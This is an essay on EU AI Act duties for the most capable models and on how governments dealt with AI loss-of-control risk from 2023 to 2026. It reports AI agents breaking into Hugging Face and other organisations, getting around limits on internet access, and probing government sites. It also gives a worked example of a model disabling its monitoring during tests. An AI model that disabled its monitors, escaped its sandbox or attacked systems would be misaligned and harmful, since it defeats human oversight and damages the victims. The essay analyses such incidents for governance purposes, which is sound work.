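The European Union already expects AI companies to decide in advance which test results would stop them from releasing a model. It adopted the AI Act in 2024, and in 2025 a group of experts wrote a code explaining how makers of the most capable models should comply. The rules cover any company that offers such a model in Europe, even if the model is free or the company is based elsewhere. They turn part of the argument about catastrophic risk into legal duties, with paperwork, deadlines and fines.

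### Where the law draws the line

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The Act defines a systemic risk as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models. The risk must be able to harm health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole, and to spread through the products built on the model. The Act's explanatory text mentions weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control, such as models that copy themselves or train other models.

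Nobody can measure such a risk before a model exists, so the Act starts with the computation used to train it. If training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit ten times lower and forbids training above it, whereas exceeding the Act's threshold only brings extra duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were making.

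Computation is a rough guide to danger. DeepSeek-V3 fell below the threshold, although it competed with the best models of its time. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its test results and how many businesses use it. A company whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk, but it has to base its argument on what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

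Companies with a model in this category must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

### How these models entered the bill

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, published its draft of the AI Act in 2021. The draft regulated uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and had no rules for general-purpose models. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament later added a chapter on these models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

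The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, lobbied from 2021 for the law to cover general-purpose models. OpenAI, by contrast, told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, according to a document that TIME published in 2023. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the gap in the draft hard to defend.

A year later, with negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding duties. They wanted to protect European developers, above all Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in Paris, whose advisers included a former French digital minister. The compromise of December 2023 placed light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones only on those above the threshold, which probably no European model had crossed by then. Fear of catastrophe gave negotiators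 a reason for the stricter tier, but the tier may have passed partly because it put so little burden on European companies.

The EU's limited powers also shaped the rules. It can regulate its internal market, but national security remains the responsibility of its member states. So although the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies should guard against weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, its stated overarching objective is "to improve the functioning of the internal market". The EU responded to these threats with product regulation, whereas theorists of securitisation would expect threats on this scale to justify exceptional measures.

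### What the Code asks of companies

The Code of Practice is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign it must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance in its own way. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed by July 2026. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed.

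That chapter contains most of what matters for catastrophic risk. Companies must always assess four risks, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

They must also look for other risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed among the possible causes. Complying with the Code therefore includes assessing a risk that sceptics call "speculative".

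For each risk, the company works out how the harm might come about, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with limits it set for itself beforehand, usually based on what a model can do. If the risk is too high, the company has to reduce it and assess it again, or not go ahead. Limits based on abilities partly avoid the dispute over the probability of extinction, though someone still has to judge which abilities are too dangerous. An engineer can test whether a model can copy itself to another computer without knowing the chance that it will end civilisation.

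The Code is also more specific than most writing on catastrophic risk about who must act. Each company has to assign four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines in detail. In practice, a committee of the board might oversee risk, the managers who build the models would be responsible for managing it, a risk officer would support and monitor them, and internal auditors would check all of this. The company must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power.

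### From notification to a fine

Suppose that a Californian company with yearly sales of €20 billion plans a model with 400 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, to train it on. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The company can do this calculation before training starts. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the Act expects companies to know in advance that they will cross the threshold, because training takes so much planning. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. Under the Code, it then has four weeks to finish a safety framework that sets out its tests and limits.

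Suppose a company sets its limit for loss of control at a model that can switch off its monitoring and copy itself to an outside computer without help. Engineers run quick tests during training, and outside evaluators test the finished model, unless the company can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed. The model switches off its monitoring in 4 of 200 runs but never copies itself. The company has to leave a safety margin, so it adds a second monitor, takes away some of the model's tools and tests again. This time the model switches off its monitoring in only 1 of 200 runs, and the company decides to release it. The company has to send a report explaining its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but it doesn't need any official's approval for the release.

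Six months later an agent running on the model breaks into a hospital network in Lyon. The company has five days to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. Officials can start with what the European Commission's *Article 91* calls a structured dialogue, and then demand documents. If the answers don't satisfy them, they can evaluate the model themselves, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict its availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher:

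0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The company can appeal to the EU's courts.

Whether a €600 million fine deters a company depends on how much the company gains by rushing. If three more months of testing would have cost it €1 billion in profit, even a certain fine would not have deterred it, and with a 30% chance of the maximum, the expected fine is only €180 million. A ban from the European market would cost it more, at €4 billion a year in revenue if Europe accounts for a fifth of its sales. But a ban would also harm European hospitals and banks that rely on the model, so officials would hesitate to impose one. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

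### The first months of enforcement

Companies have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Some letters asked about security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models in use. Many others went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data, a duty with little bearing on catastrophe. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but a company that ignores one or answers it misleadingly risks the full 3% fine.

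The AI Office faced a harder case after the summer's break-ins, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and, during tests, Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations. Citing a report by Euronews, Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies sent documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Google disclosed a similar incident with its Gemini model in September. Officials wanted to know, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

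KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the two companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had used the weakest of them on the most serious incidents available and was close to using the next strongest.

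The commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, doesn't seem to have acted out of fear of extinction. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, from cash.ch, quotes her as saying that companies' warnings about extinction could be part of their marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The greatest advantage of turning the argument about loss of control into law is probably that an official can enforce the rule without believing the argument.

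### A regulator that learns from the regulated

The policy scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer call this style "management-based regulation". Officials tell companies to analyse their own risks and write a plan, instead of prescribing a technology or a result. Governments regulate food safety and chemical plants this way, usually when companies understand the dangers better than officials do and differ too much for one rule to fit them all. Both conditions hold for AI. There is some evidence that this kind of regulation works. In a 2007 study, Lori Bennear found that American factories subject to planning requirements cut their toxic releases more than others did, though the effect lasted only about six years. She could measure this because factories must report their releases every year, whereas nobody publishes yearly figures on how close AI models came to escaping.

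Legislators left the details to experts because they could hardly rewrite the law for every new model. These experts were unelected, and their choices reflect their backgrounds and views. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, has warned for years that AI could escape human control. The Act's explanatory text had mentioned problems of control before he was appointed, which weakens any suspicion that he wrote his own fears into the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, made the opposite complaint, that AI companies had privileged access to the drafters through their own workshops.

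Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends a regulator to its own interests. The economist George Stigler, who made the idea famous in 1971, thought industries usually get the regulation they want. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard of proof, which requires evidence that the industry pushed policy away from the public interest, not just friendly contact. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, describes the AI Office as very cooperative before August 2026, but it then demanded more when the voluntary documents fell short. That looks like a regulator starting with persuasion and escalating, which many scholars recommend. An office that accepted a weak safety limit because the company had written it would look more like capture.

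Dependence on companies' information is better documented than capture. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026). According to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), however, Commission officials said both companies had told them before going public. In both accounts, the Commission depended on what the companies chose to disclose. American aviation regulators similarly relied on Boeing's employees to certify much of the 737 MAX, and they understood too little about the flight software that contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths.

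The Commission can also get information from employees, who can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool, and from businesses that build on a model, which can complain about its maker. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure facilities to test models itself. But it needs access to the models, which can depend on the US government as well as on the companies. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that American export control orders made the EU wait months to examine Anthropic's Mythos, and that an official admitted this could happen again.

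The same article reports that the AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work, which Benifei considers far too few. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a new panel of 60 independent scientists who advise the office. Part-time advisers can spot a weak argument in a safety report, but they can't spend a month reconstructing how OpenAI's agents got out of a test. The people best able to do that mostly work for the companies, at salaries no EU official earns.

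Illinois tries to get around this shortage with a law that relies on independent audits of AI developers. The evaluators in the European Code test a model, while an auditor would normally check whether a company kept its own safety promises, so the two could complement each other. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of experts, depending on the risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective. But an auditor who wants to be hired again may go easy on the company. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random and paid them from a common fund. These auditors were 80% less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. Who chooses and pays the auditor may therefore matter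 as much as what the law requires the auditor to check. An American state also has far less bargaining power than the EU if a company threatens to leave.

### Whether companies elsewhere follow the rules

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for companies applying European rules worldwide because one product is cheaper than two. The effect requires a large market that companies don't want to lose, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, and a product that is hard to vary between markets. Companies can vary AI models only partly. They can turn off a feature for European users, release a model in Europe later than in America, or keep it out of the EU entirely, as Meta did with one of its models in 2024. But a company can't protect a model's weights from theft only in Europe, and once it has tested a model for dangerous abilities, the results hold everywhere. The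 duties to secure weights and test for dangerous abilities, which are the most important for safety, are therefore also the most likely to spread.

Most of the signatories are American, which suggests that the EU market is large enough to get foreign companies to sign. Their signatures are weaker evidence that the Code changed what they do, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had similar safety policies before the experts finished drafting it. But under the Code, a company can no longer drop a promise simply because its competitors are moving ahead, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. It can still rewrite its limits, but it has to give the AI Office its reasons.

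The US government may do more than the companies to limit the effect of the EU's rules. Soares reports that after the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American firms and said it would pay "a very big price". A trade war over a fine would cost European carmakers far more than any AI company, and carmakers have influence with national governments. Campaigners and researchers still urged the Commission to use its powers early, because companies will draw lasting conclusions from the first few months.

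### How far the law reaches into the laboratory

The summer's break-ins all happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. The Act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research or prototyping before release, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Benifei and three other members of the Parliament conclude that the law leaves Europeans "unprotected" in that phase. But Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. A Commission spokesman argues that the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

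Both readings have some merit, and a court may have to choose between them. The Commission's is stronger for a company that later sells the model, or that was testing one already on sale, because officials can ask afterwards whether the company dealt with the risks of development. It is much weaker for a model that is never released. A company could set off an intelligence explosion with AI that it used only for its own research, and argue that it had placed nothing on any market. The Code calls for signatories to assess their models at intervals during development, which helps, but a company can interpret a voluntary code narrowly and the AI Office would struggle to notice.

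Even on the Commission's reading, officials would mostly act after something had gone wrong. Withdrawing a model from the European market stops French hospitals from using it, but doesn't switch it off in a data centre in Virginia. The law is most useful before a loss of control. It requires companies to check for deception and self-copying, record what they find, and name the manager who accepted the risk. An engineer who thinks a launch is reckless can point to a legal duty, and can tell the AI Office anonymously if nobody listens. If small failures come before large ones, governments may learn of the small ones through these reports.

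The Act doesn't cover military systems. A European army may deploy an agent that no company could sell to a bank, and the AI Office has no right to ask how it was tested. The Act also doesn't cover a foreign government's secret project, or a Chinese or American developer that offers nothing in Europe, although publishing a model's weights for anyone to download generally counts as offering it. A company that considered the duties too heavy could stay out of the European market, and Europeans would still be affected if it lost control of its AI.

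## How governments took up, dropped and resumed the question of control, 2023–2026

European negotiators agreed on the outline of their AI rules in December 2023, when fear of losing control of AI was unusually high on governments' agendas. By mid-2025, American and British ministers hardly mentioned this risk in public. By late 2026, the American and Chinese presidents were discussing how to keep people in charge of AI. AI became more capable throughout, so its progress alone can't explain why politicians lost interest halfway through.

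### A warning, a summit and two institutes

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had met them less than a week earlier, and in June he announced an international summit on AI safety. In a speech that October, he said that in the most extreme cases humanity could "lose control of AI completely", though he didn't think anyone should lose sleep over it yet. The subject probably also appealed to him because Britain had left the EU and wanted influence over technology policy, and because DeepMind was based in London.

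The declaration from the November summit at Bletchley Park warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of problems in keeping AI under control. The United States and China both signed it, but it imposed no obligations. The summit's more modest but longer-lasting results were two government institutes. Britain turned a taskforce into an AI Safety Institute and hired researchers from AI companies, and the United States created its own institute inside NIST, the government's standards laboratory. Both could test new models for dangerous abilities, but they needed companies' permission to test models before release and could not block a release.

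President Biden had signed a stronger measure two days before the summit. His executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to legally require companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold, and about its safety tests. The next president could revoke the order without Congress.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing a model. Ten countries and the EU also agreed to link their safety institutes.

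### The turn to opportunity and security

The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, was about investment. President Macron announced investments of 109 billion euros, and JD Vance, the American vice president, told the audience that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and Britain complained that the text contained too little about national security.

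Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and in June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included examining foreign AI, and that autumn it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones.

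Policy changed less than the new names suggest. The British institute went on studying how to control AI, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on giving AI systems the right goals. The American government's AI plan from the same month was titled *Winning the Race*, but it also recommended funding research on control. Ministers largely stopped mentioning loss of control in speeches, while their governments continued to fund some work on it. An office with staff and a research programme can outlast the minister who set it up, which is a good reason to count institutes among the more important results of 2023.

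India held the fourth summit in February 2026, with the spread of AI's benefits as its main theme. More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed the declaration, including the United States and China. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States could still endorse the declaration because it committed governments to so little. Over the four summits, support for the texts grew as the commitments in them became vaguer.

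### What the scientific panels can settle

The report commissioned at Bletchley, now called the International AI Safety Report, appeared in full in January 2025. About 100 experts worked on it, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. It recorded deep disagreement among experts about loss of control, which some thought implausible, some thought likely, and others thought fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The second edition, in February 2026, judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant ways. The break-in at Hugging Face five months later was a clear example of that improvement, though it didn't refute the judgement, since people regained control. TIME reported that the United States declined to back the second edition.

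The United Nations set up a separate panel of 40 scientists in August 2025, along with a yearly dialogue between governments. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel is not allowed to deal with military AI or to recommend policies in its reports.

Both panels resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but they lack its line-by-line government approval of summaries, a slow process that makes it awkward for governments to dispute the findings later. Governments have no final say over the text of the AI safety report, so it can be quicker and blunter, but a government that dislikes the findings can ignore them. Neither panel can answer the question that divides the experts, because they disagree mostly about systems that nobody has built.

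### Who names a threat, and who accepts it

According to securitisation theory, a claim that something threatens survival changes policy only if an audience accepts it. In 2023 scientists and company heads presented AI as a threat to humanity, and Sunak and Biden partly accepted that claim. On this account, policy shifted in 2025 because the claim that China would overtake the United States had become more persuasive. Nathan Sears found that claims about national security had also prevailed over claims about humanity's survival in earlier cases, such as the atomic bomb.

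Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, examined both claims in 25 American texts by government bodies, technical organisations and experts, CNN, and The New York Times. They labelled passages by theme and counted how often the themes occurred together. Control coincided with catastrophe 41 times and with an adversary 13 times. Militarisation coincided with an adversary 18 times and never with catastrophe. This suggests that discussion of catastrophe was mostly separate from discussion of military rivalry. The numbers are small, though, and "control" is an ambiguous label, since it could refer to export controls as well as to human control of AI systems.

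Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also distinguish two ways of talking about danger. Officials use threat language to identify an enemy, demand urgency and justify measures such as secrecy. They use risk language to describe conditions that might lead to harm and to call for monitoring and safety margins. Biden's order mostly used risk language, and a 2024 State Department statement used neither. A document's language seems to depend on the job of the office that wrote it.

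That finding suggests why China was the more persuasive threat. Washington already had offices for stopping foreign rivals, with laws they could use at once. The Commerce Department could tighten controls on chips without waiting for Congress. The only office for stopping American companies from losing control of their own products was a small institute that depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation. The argument about China also suited the companies. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted work and American ones could not.

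Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend risk language because they expect it to produce more durable and cooperative policy. An analysis of texts can't show whether it does, and the American record since then gives some reason for doubt. Claims about the Chinese threat led to rules with penalties, while talk of managing risk led mostly to promises.

### Where the race story came from

In 2018 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes rivals suspicious and makes caution look like weakness. Ó hÉigeartaigh later traced the story that China is racing to superintelligence mainly to Americans.

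China's published plans partly support his account. A 2017 plan aimed to make the country a world centre of AI by 2030, and one from August 2025 is mostly about using AI throughout the economy. Neither describes a sprint to superintelligence. But Alibaba's chief executive has announced superintelligence as a goal, and DeepSeek's founder has long said that he wants to build AGI. The story's origin is also weak evidence about whether it is still false, because Chinese officials have heard for years that the United States intends to dominate the world with AI, and that would give any government a reason to compete.

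In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), the Chinese political scientist Jinghan Zeng argued that Beijing also presents AI as a security problem, and that it does so to get local governments, companies and the public behind its AI policy. A risk presented this way can still be real. Zeng thought the approach could backfire by making China more nationalistic about technology and damaging its relations with the West.

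Aschenbrenner called the American version of the story "AGI realism", the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that it must avoid disaster along the way. One critic accepts that AI affects security but denies that all AI progress has to be treated as a threat. When DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones in January 2025, for example, officials and commentators worried mostly that the company was Chinese, and much less that anyone could now download a powerful model and use it without restrictions. A government could instead single out the dangerous uses, such as putting AI in charge of weapons, and treat the rest as ordinary industry.

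The same critic doubts that a technological lead wins most conflicts. The United States had better weapons than the Taliban in every category and still left Afghanistan, because it cared less about the outcome. This argument is sensible for limited wars, but an AGI realist would answer that superintelligence is different. The advice to separate dangerous AI from the rest is more useful, although it is hard to follow because the same model can help a factory plan its deliveries and an army plan an invasion.

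### What makes a shock change policy

DeepSeek's release also shows that persuasion only partly explains what governments did. Aschenbrenner had given much the same warning seven months earlier. After the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, Trump called the model a "wake-up call", and two weeks later Vance gave his speech in Paris.

Policy scholars call a shock of this kind a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997), defines it as a sudden and fairly rare event that causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that officials and the public learn about at the same time. People who want a new policy can use the event to argue for it, while defenders of the existing policy have a reason to dismiss the event as a fluke.

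A shock is rarely enough to change policy. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a policy changes when attention to a problem coincides with a workable proposal and favourable politics. Such moments soon pass. For example, Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Congress then passed a law within seventeen months, helped by drafts left over from the earlier arguments.

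The incidents of 2026 met only some of these standards. They showed that worse harm was possible, and several proposals were ready. But the public saw nobody injured, there was little to film, and most of the details came from the companies that had caused the incidents.

### The summer of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July was the largest incident. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations in tests going back to April, and it disclosed a fourth case in September. OpenAI then revealed that its agents had probed American government websites. On 20 September, another of its agents got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

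The companies responded before any government did. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and suspended its riskier training for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped most work in which its most capable models could use tools. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October because the model did not reliably follow instructions in tests. These were real sacrifices in a competitive market, but each company alone decided when to stop and could resume when it chose.

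On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for a slowdown. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators whatever other companies did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. Coordinating the pace is harder, partly because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's permission.

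Trump at first rejected restrictions on AI, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (September 2026). But on 29 September he and six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject. The firms will police themselves, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

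The chemical industry's experience is a discouraging precedent. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety programme with no penalties for failing to follow it. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that the programme's members had cut their pollution more slowly than other companies.

Nuclear power companies did better. Nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they created an institute to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributes its success partly to their fear that another accident anywhere would close the whole industry, and partly to the government regulator's backing. AI companies have some of the same fear, since one company's disaster could bring strict laws for all of them. But no federal regulator can shut down a data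 centre the way the nuclear regulator could shut down a reactor.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China acted at about the same time. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

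On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected America and China to advance their dialogue at the next summit, in Shenzhen, and to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would have been a useful start, since it needed no treaty.

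The presidents met on 19 November, within the deadline, but their governments described the result differently. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but he said nothing specific about armed forces. Neither account describes an exchange of testing methods.

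Bessent's version covers far more operations than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, and is therefore more ambitious but much less clear. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. An officer who has to confirm 300 targets in an hour has twelve seconds for each and is hardly deciding anything. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, warned in VOA's article that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

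The understanding also wouldn't have covered the break-ins that put control back on the agenda, because the agents belonged to private companies.

On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because superintelligence might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for him and reports that he gave no details. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he also said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the press conference, using his abbreviation for superintelligence. Days earlier, in Shenzhen, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Trump was describing AI both as a danger to the two countries and as a contest between them. Bessent connected these ideas by arguing that American companies had to stay ahead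 because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he keeps to that, it rules out the part of Plan A that would place each country's data centres where the other could destroy them.

### Outages, an election and a dismissal

A second possible focusing event, in November, affected many more people than the summer's break-ins. Outages stopped air travel across the United States, took down Microsoft's email and interrupted banks and a National Security Agency network. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* attributes the outages to patches for software flaws that AI had found. The government's top intelligence official described the outages as separate maintenance and technical problems and ruled out a coordinated attack, according to The Straits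 Times' *Trump ousts cyber director after tech outages spark criticism*.

Both accounts can be true. Suppose that each urgent patch has a one in a thousand chance of causing a serious outage, and that 200 large organisations normally install one a month. The chance of at least one outage in a month is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

If AI finds so many flaws that each organisation has to install ten patches a month, the chance becomes

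1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

and the expected number of outages is two. Each would be a separate fault with its own cause, although AI was behind the increase. These numbers are invented, but they show why an official can truthfully deny a connection that a critic can truthfully assert.

Birkland would expect such a dispute, because whoever defines the event also defines what the government should do about it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero" information linking the failures to each other. WFTV's *White House taps Kirsten Davies as cyber chief after outages rattle Americans* (2026) reports that even firm supporters of Trump accused the administration of lying or hiding the cause. The clearest result so far has been the removal of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. His duties had included carrying out a June executive order meant to give the government more information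 about AI models before their release. Governments often respond to disasters by replacing an official, because doing so is quick and leaves policy unchanged.

The politics of AI may change more than policy has so far. Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and from January every Trump nominee will need Democratic votes in the Senate (Hanson 2026, *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*). Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the sabotage strategy and is now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of something a thousand times smarter than they are. Trump can veto such a bill, though, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. Many of the voters who turned against AI companies in the election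 were also objecting to data centres near their homes, and a candidate can promise them cheaper electricity without addressing the risk of extinction.

### Binding rules and announcements

Most of what governments and companies announced in these three years had no penalty attached.

| Measure | Is it legally binding? | What happens to someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | No | Nothing |
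| Biden's reporting order, 2023 | Yes, until January 2025 | Legal penalties while it lasted |
| Companies' promises in Seoul, 2024 | No | Bad publicity |
| California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses, 2026 | No | Nothing, since each company decides for itself |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Embarrassment |
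| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | No, and nobody has published a text | Nothing stated |
| American rules on remote access to chips, November 2026 | Yes | Fines or prison |

The EU's rules are binding, though officials have only begun to enforce them. The last two rows show the difference between binding and non-binding measures most clearly. Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted China's ability to rent advanced chips in other countries. The restriction took effect as law, while the understanding on human control remained a statement Bessent had made on television.

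Kingdon's account fits this pattern quite well. The incidents drew attention, and proposals such as outside audits and an incident channel had been available for years. But Trump still opposed anything that might slow American companies, so he adopted the proposals in forms that couldn't slow them. Securitisation theory explains why the chip rules faced less resistance, since Washington had already accepted that China was the threat. Neither theory could have predicted the White House accord. After two months, it is also too early to say the incidents failed as focusing events, since the law that followed the Exxon Valdez spill took much longer.

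### A channel compared with the hotline

The hotline between Washington and Moscow is the obvious precedent for the incident channel. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's most important letters. In June 1963 the two governments signed an agreement that listed the cable routes, the backup radio link and the machines each side would supply. The line opened on 30 August as a teleprinter link, not a telephone, and operators tested it every hour.

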